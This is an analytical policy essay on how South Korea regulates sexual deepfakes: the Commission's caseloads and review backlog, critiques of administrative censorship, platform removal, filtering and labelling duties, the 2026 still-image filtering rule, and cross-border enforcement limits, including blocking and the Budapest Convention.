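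These numbers depend not only on how many sexual deepfakes exist but also on how many people report them and how hard the staff look. The Commission more than doubled its monitors in the middle of the 2024 crisis, just as publicity was encouraging victims to come forward, so some of that year's jump must reflect better detection. One video can also lead to many cases if people post it on many sites. Much of the material shows celebrities. In the first half of 2026, the most common type put the faces of Korean entertainers, such as pop idols, into pornography. The caseload is therefore a poor measure of how often students target their classmates.

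The commission's caseload fell by 32% in 2025, but other counts rose. Police recorded 1,060 deepfake sex crimes in the first seven months of 2025, compared with 1,202 in the whole of 2024, Human Rights Now reports. The national support centre's cases of faked or edited images rose from 1,384 to 1,616, according to 김민아 and 안희정. (The centre's 2024 figure is lower than the 1,807 that 백 and 박 give, so the two must count differently, but the comparison between years holds.) The caseload probably fell because fewer cases were reaching a commission that couldn't decide them, rather than because the problem had shrunk by a third.

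The number of decisions is a different measure. In the first half of 2026 the successor commission issued 33,869 correction requests over digital sex crimes. 박 lists 18,604 for secretly filmed material, 16,179 for sexual deepfakes and 86 for other material, which adds up to 34,869, or 1,000 too many. The deepfake figure is almost certainly a misprint for 15,179, which would make the sum correct and match the article's 44.8% share for deepfakes.

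By October, correction requests over sexual deepfakes had reached 19,197. That means about 15,000 were made in the first half of the year, presumably nearly all after the panel first met in March, and only about 4,000 in the months that followed. The commission seems to have been working through its backlog in the spring. Even so, all 33,869 requests would account for less than half of the 69,000 items that Kim described. Some of the rest may have disappeared on their own or been removed voluntarily.

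### Should officials decide what comes down?

Critics of the Commission have long argued that judges, not political appointees, should decide what people may publish. In *통신심의 실태에 관한 비판적 고찰*, 양선희 and 김재영 (2011) examined the 2010 minutes of the subcommittee that reviewed online content, focusing on posts it had classed as violations of the National Security Act or as "other" illegal information. They looked for signs that review was too broad, careless, arbitrary or inexpert. They accept that the reviews did not meet the formal definition of censorship, which South Korea's constitution bans, but argue that the reviews could still be censorship in substance because they could discourage people from speaking.

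The courts have mostly sided with the state. Besides upholding correction requests, the Constitutional Court in 2020 upheld a separate rule that lets portals hide a post for 30 days when someone asks for its deletion. Critics worry that the rule, which can protect victims of abuse, can also protect institutions from embarrassment. Asia Economy's *Constitutional Court* describes one complainant in the case, a blogger whose post about a former president's "phone politics" disappeared after a church asked the portal to delete it.

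In July 2011, one of the Commission's own members posted images on his blog that the Commission had found obscene, as part of a series he called a censor's diary. Prosecutors charged him with displaying obscene material. The Supreme Court (대법원) reasoned that publishing obscene images can be acceptable when they form part of a scholarly, artistic or similar discussion that offsets the harm. Reviewers can easily miss this kind of context when they work through thousands of cases quickly.

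In 2019 internet providers began using a new technique to block encrypted websites, and more than 230,000 people signed a petition against it. The government replied that the Commission, which chose the sites, was independent. But the President appointed all nine members, so the reply was not very reassuring. The fights over appointments in 2021 suggest that the parties also thought the seats were worth controlling.

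The reply is that victims cannot wait for courts. Human Rights Watch's *South Korea* (2021) found that women and girls had great difficulty pursuing criminal cases or civil claims over digital sex crimes. Lee Eun-ui, a victims' lawyer interviewed by 김민아 and 안희정, says that victims carry much of the burden of gathering the clues that would identify an offender. The Commission can act with only the address of a page, whereas a court case needs a defendant, and often there isn't one yet. People keep copying the image in the meantime, so even a victim who wins in court may get the judgment too late to stop it from spreading.

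The reply seems right for sexual deepfakes. The person shown can usually say at once that the image is fake and that she never agreed to it, and removing something lawful by mistake normally does little harm to public debate. Neither is true of a post that criticises a politician or a church. The better answer to the critics is to keep the quick procedure for sexual deepfakes and give uploaders a real chance to object afterwards. The 15-day right to object was a start, but it is of little use to people who never learn that the Commission acted.

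Supporters of administrative review should worry more about vacant seats on the Commission. The main argument for letting officials decide is speed, but for ten months they were slower than many courts would have been. Letting the remaining members, or a judge on call, approve urgent removals during a vacancy would solve most of this problem.

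## What platforms must do, and what can be enforced

When the crisis broke in August 2024, large platforms in South Korea already had to remove sexual deepfakes that people reported to them, screen uploads, and publish yearly figures. The Assembly created these duties in 2020, after the Nth Room case, by amending the Telecommunications Business Act and the law on information networks (the Network Act). A duty to label AI-generated content followed in January 2026.

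| Duty | Legal basis | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Remove material after a report | Telecommunications Business Act, Article 22-5(1) | December 2020 |
| Check uploads against known illegal material | Telecommunications Business Act, Article 22-5(2) | December 2021 for video, July 2026 for still images |
| Report yearly on removals | Network Act, Article 64-5 | December 2020 |
| Label AI-generated content | AI Basic Act, Article 31 | 22 January 2026 |

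### The duties of 2020 and their gaps

Companies must promptly delete or block secretly filmed material, sexual deepfakes and child sexual exploitation material once they learn of it, usually from a victim or an organisation acting for her. The official request form, which the government issued in December 2020, asks for the web address and a screenshot. If a company deliberately fails to delete or block the material promptly, the regulator can impose a surcharge of up to 3% of the related revenue.

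The filtering duty applies to fewer companies. It covers paid file-sharing sites, as well as social networks, forums, chat services and search portals with annual revenue of at least 1 billion won (about $750,000) or at least 100,000 daily users. *'성 착취물' 등 불법영상 14만여 건 삭제·차단* (장, 2026) reports that 83 providers, including Naver, Kakao, Google and Meta, filed yearly reports for 2025 under the same thresholds. Providers that do not filter risk criminal penalties. The *Telecommunications Business Act*, in CYRILLA's English version, also forbids anyone to disable or bypass the filters without authority.

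The biggest gap in the law was private chats. Joselgina reports in *Controversy Over 'Private Censorship' Surrounding n-Ban Room Prevention Law* that when internet companies complained of "private censorship" in 2020, the regulator replied that the law did not cover private conversations such as those on KakaoTalk. Matsuo makes the same point about Telegram's chat rooms in *Deepfakes and Korean Society*. So although the laws followed a scandal in closed Telegram rooms, they did not require anyone to filter such rooms. There was a good reason for this, because a company cannot screen private messages without inspecting everyone's correspondence, but it meant that in 2024 the duties applied mainly to copies that had already leaked onto the open internet.

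Another gap was still pictures, which the legal definition of illegal material covers but which the regulator left out of filtering until the technology for comparing images was ready. A user could therefore repeatedly post a known fake photograph of a student without triggering a filter, although the platform had to remove each copy once someone reported it.

### What the Commission asked of platforms in 2024

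On 5 September 2024 the Assembly's committee for science and communications held a forum on sexual deepfakes. Lee Dong-su, head of the Commission's digital sex crime bureau, said the Commission was preparing to meet global platforms the following month and to send letters seeking cooperation to 11 companies subject to its correction requests. Asia Economy's *KCSC to Discuss Measures Against Deepfake Sex Crimes with Global Platforms* reports that he also promised closer work with British and Australian bodies and with internet hotlines in France and the Netherlands. The Commission sought cooperation because it had few means of forcing foreign companies to act.

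Lee Hae-won, a law professor at Kangwon National University, argued at the forum that platforms should look for sexual deepfakes themselves instead of waiting for victims to report them. Heo Wook of Meta Korea replied that the company already deleted enough sexual material and watermarked AI-generated images even where no law required it. The regulator's representative preferred to start with existing law and said that doubling the Commission's monitoring staff would allow prompt processing.

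Telegram had long ignored official deletion requests. Its leadership and servers were abroad, and Matsuo writes that it began responding to the Commission only after the Korean media covered the story. On 3 September the Commission announced that Telegram had apologised, deleted 25 videos at its request and provided a dedicated email address, which the press called a hotline. French police had arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, ten days earlier, so South Korean pressure may not have been the only reason Telegram cooperated.

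The hotline was useful because it finally gave the Commission a contact at Telegram. But 25 videos is very few compared with the Commission's caseload that year. The Commission also had to know about an item before it could ask Telegram to delete it, which is difficult when the item is in a closed chat room.

### What happened to the proposals of autumn 2024

Politicians and officials discussed five further measures that autumn. Most of them either existed already in some form or did not clearly become law:

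- **Fines.** The surcharge for deliberate failure to remove material dates from 2020, and the autumn's amendments did not clearly add a new one for platforms.
- **Deadlines.** The law requires prompt removal but appears to set no number of hours. The 24-hour target is the Commission's own.
- **A local representative.** The Network Act has required large foreign companies to name a domestic agent since 2019. The AI Basic Act added a similar duty for large foreign AI companies in January 2026.
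- **A youth-protection officer.** This duty, in Article 42-3 of the Network Act, is also older than the crisis. The regulator asked Telegram to appoint an officer in November 2024, and it did so that month.
- **Watermarks.** The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and its labelling duty took effect on 22 January 2026.

The Network Act did change that autumn, and the version promulgated on 3 December 2024, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2024) has translated in outline, contains an Article 4-2 on policies to prevent harm from synthesised videos. The article concerns government policy and does not itself require platforms to remove anything. A later amendment to the Act took effect on 7 July 2026. The large portals Naver and Daum responded by adding procedures for reports of illegal and false information to their policies, according to Edaily's *허위조작정보법 시행* (2026).

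### What labels can do

The labelling duty applies to companies that offer generative AI products or services. They must tell users that AI produced the output, and make this especially clear when the output could pass for real. The duty does not apply to an ordinary user who makes a deepfake, or to a platform merely because it hosts one.

Some platforms go further under their own rules. 박 (2026) found in *웃고 넘긴 AI 딥페이크, 누군가에겐 범죄…플랫폼 책임 어디까지* that TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated scenes and that YouTube asks uploaders to disclose them. Kakao labels AI-made short videos and asks for corrections when a label is missing. None of the platforms 박 compared had a separate reporting category for deepfakes, because they treat deepfakes as sexual or violent content.

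Labels do little about sexual deepfakes. They may reassure a victim who fears that people will think the picture is real, as most students in the 2024 school survey did. But a labelled sexual deepfake is still illegal and humiliating, and its maker can crop out a visible label or use a tool that doesn't add one. The labelling duty is better suited to fraud and political fakes, where the harm depends on deceiving the viewer.

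### Filtering pictures since July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the regulator extended the filtering duty to still images. The rule applies to about 80 providers, including Google, X, Meta, Naver and Kakao, according to *구글·메타·네카오 등, 불법 촬영된 이미지 기술적 차단 의무화* (홍, 2026). The regulator said it had told companies in 2020 that it would do this once the technology was ready, and had briefed them again in December 2025. It is treating the time until 31 December 2026 as a guidance period.

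Before a picture goes online, the software converts it to a digital fingerprint, a set of numbers describing its visual features. It blocks the upload if the fingerprint matches one in the shared database of material that commissioners have judged illegal. This should catch many resized or slightly edited copies, but it won't recognise a new deepfake whose fingerprint isn't in the database yet.

The filter therefore protects victims only after someone has found the image and commissioners have decided the case. The ten-month gap in reviews presumably also kept new entries out of the database.

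A separate agreement may help with new images. In June 2026, the regulator and two ministries agreed to use AI detection models for a first check of reported or suspicious material, according to *방미통위·행안부·성평등부, AI로 딥페이크 범죄 대응* (홍, 2026). The models should speed up officials' work, but the agreement does not require platforms to search for new deepfakes.

Many users of online communities objected to image filtering. SBS Star's *Mandatory Image Censorship?* (2026) reports fears of surveillance and prior censorship. The regulator answered that no person looks at the uploads and that the software only blocks material already found to be illegal. This is a good answer as long as its database contains nothing else, but the software could block any picture that officials added. The public therefore needs a way to check what kinds of material are in the database and to challenge mistakes.

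Even if the list contains only what it should, the filter can make mistakes. Offenders can use small edits to evade software that requires a near-exact match, but software that accepts looser matches will sometimes block innocent pictures. *South Korean Online Communities Will Need to Scan Every Images* (2026), a post on a privacy forum, claims that earlier filters blocked swimsuit photos, cartoons and even algebra problems. The post offers no evidence, but the regulator could settle the matter by publishing how often users successfully appeal.

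Cost is the strongest objection. SBS Star's *Censorship?* (2026) describes the expensive servers that operators must run. After a government briefing, the owner of Ruliweb, a large gaming community, wrote that operators had said they could not get the equipment in time and that officials had replied that the July date would not change. The regulator says it is distributing the technology and helping companies adopt it. Small hobby forums are exempt, but a site with 100,000 daily users must comply even if it has little income. The government should pay for the equipment in such cases, because closing a site or banning all pictures is an unreasonable way to protect victims.

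### One picture on three services

Suppose a student finds the same fake sexual picture of herself on a public Naver blog, on Instagram and on an overseas pornography site.

Naver must remove a sexual deepfake after the victim reports it. Its reporting form asks for her name, date of birth and the address of the post. Once commissioners have judged the picture illegal, Naver must also check new uploads against it. If Naver refused, the regulator could issue an order or impose a surcharge, and prosecutors could bring charges for failing to have filters in place. Naver has strong reasons to comply because its offices, staff and money are in South Korea.

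Meta, which owns Instagram, has the same legal duties. The regulator can enforce them to some extent because Meta has an office in Korea and earns money there. In February 2025 the regulator took action against Twitter, Google and others for failing in their duty to prevent the spread of illegal material, according to a ZDNet Korea headline. 장 reports that every company that received an order or guidance in 2025 over missing technical measures had since improved them.

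Meta's own rules may help the student more than Korean law does. They ban realistic images of exposed genitals, including AI-generated ones, on all its services. But when Meta removes something only because of local law, it may hide it only from users in that country. For example, according to its transparency page on South Korea, updated for the second half of 2025, Meta restricted more than 750 items there involving regulated goods and suspected financial fraud after reports from the successor commission.

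Pressure on American companies also draws diplomatic objections. Financial News' *U.S. State Department Raises Concerns Over South Korea's Excessive Content Regulation* (2026) reports that two days after the July 2026 amendment to the Network Act took effect, a US State Department spokesperson warned South Korea against burdening American companies disproportionately or restricting free expression. That amendment covers far more than sexual material, so a narrow rule on deepfakes would probably meet less resistance.

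The Network Act applies to acts committed abroad, but the pornography site can ignore removal requests because the regulator has no office to inspect and no Korean assets to seize. Jung reports that Kim Byung-jun, the successor commission's team leader, told the August 2026 forum that overseas sites rarely comply with such requests and that there is "no practical way to compel them". The student's remaining option is for South Korean internet providers to block access.

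### What providers removed

In 2025 the 83 providers received 185,662 reports of illegal sexual material and removed or blocked 140,996 items, according to 장. Their filters stopped more than a million further uploads. These figures combine sexual deepfakes with secretly filmed material and child sexual exploitation material, so they do not measure how well platforms handle deepfakes.

Between 2024 and 2025, reports fell by 17.7% and removals by 22.2%. The regulator credits the filters and the companies' efforts, which may be partly right. But removals fell faster than reports, so the share of reports that companies acted on appears to have dropped from about 80% to 76%. Some of the reports they didn't act on may have been duplicates or concerned lawful material. Still, fewer removals are weak evidence of success, because police and the national support centre were seeing more deepfake cases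 in 2025.

Finding offenders through foreign companies is harder still. Police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58%. A response may be a refusal, so police probably obtained useful data from fewer than 58% of requests. The figure does not measure how often foreign companies delete images.

### What blocking leaves behind

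On 24 August 2026 the successor commission announced blocks on 64 sites that use AI to generate pornography or deepfakes, according to Edaily's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026). OECD's *South Korea Blocks 64 AI Deepfake Porn Sites for Rights Violations* (2026) reports that the sites were overseas and could turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Blocking them makes sense because it hinders a teenager acting on impulse. It does not delete pictures users have already made, or stop anyone who uses a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, or runs an image generator on a home computer.

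The national support centre collected the addresses of 34,628 illegal sites between May 2018 and May 2026 while helping victims. *정부, '불법사이트 특별수사팀' 신설* (서, 2026) reports that a government study found 6,683 of them still working. People in South Korea could open 3,832 of these without any special tools and the other 2,851 through a VPN. The government estimated that the working sites held 2.15 million videos of Koreans, some with the victims' names, jobs and contact details.

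Operators can also move a blocked site to a new address. Edaily's *불법사이트 차단 3건 중 2건이 ‘복제판’* (October 2026) reported that about two in three requests to block copyright-infringing sites concerned clones of sites already blocked. Pornography sites can evade blocking in the same way.

The government's August 2026 plan tries to address these problems, but most of it still needs legislation or agreement from companies abroad. The gender equality minister could ask internet providers directly for an emergency block, and commissioners could treat a clone of a site they had already reviewed as the same site. Platforms would have to report the user names and internet addresses of people who post suspected material. Officials would also ask foreign hosting companies to stop serving illegal sites, and would pass Korean victims' complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission. This last step is promising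 because the commission has enforced a 48-hour removal rule for intimate images, including deepfakes, on many platforms since May 2026.

The plan would also ban advertising on these sites, which comes mostly from gambling and prostitution businesses. Police records of 126 sites from 27 cases since 2021 show criminal proceeds of about 30.4 billion won. Operators can replace a blocked address in minutes, but lost income is harder to replace. The ban may therefore achieve more than further blocking, though it would not stop classmates who trade images for fun.

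### The Budapest Convention

Cho Seung-no, the Seoul cybercrime officer, urged South Korea at the same August forum to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The country has not joined, although the Council of Europe, which oversees the treaty, formally invited it in 2023. Police also want liaison offices, or "Korean desks", in the countries where major platforms are based.

Members of the convention must be able to order companies to preserve computer data quickly, and they maintain contact points that answer one another's urgent requests at any hour. A company may delete its connection records long before a formal request for legal assistance reaches it. If South Korean police asked in time, their counterparts abroad could have the records preserved while the formal request was processed.

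The United States is a member of the convention, so joining would help with many of the largest platforms, but the United Arab Emirates, where Telegram has its headquarters, is not a member. The convention deals mainly with investigating crimes and sharing evidence, and it would not oblige a foreign site to delete a picture. Privacy advocates may reasonably worry about quicker access to personal data, though an order to preserve records does not by itself give the police access to them. South Korea should join, with court approval required for disclosure, because better evidence would help police identify offenders they cannot now find.
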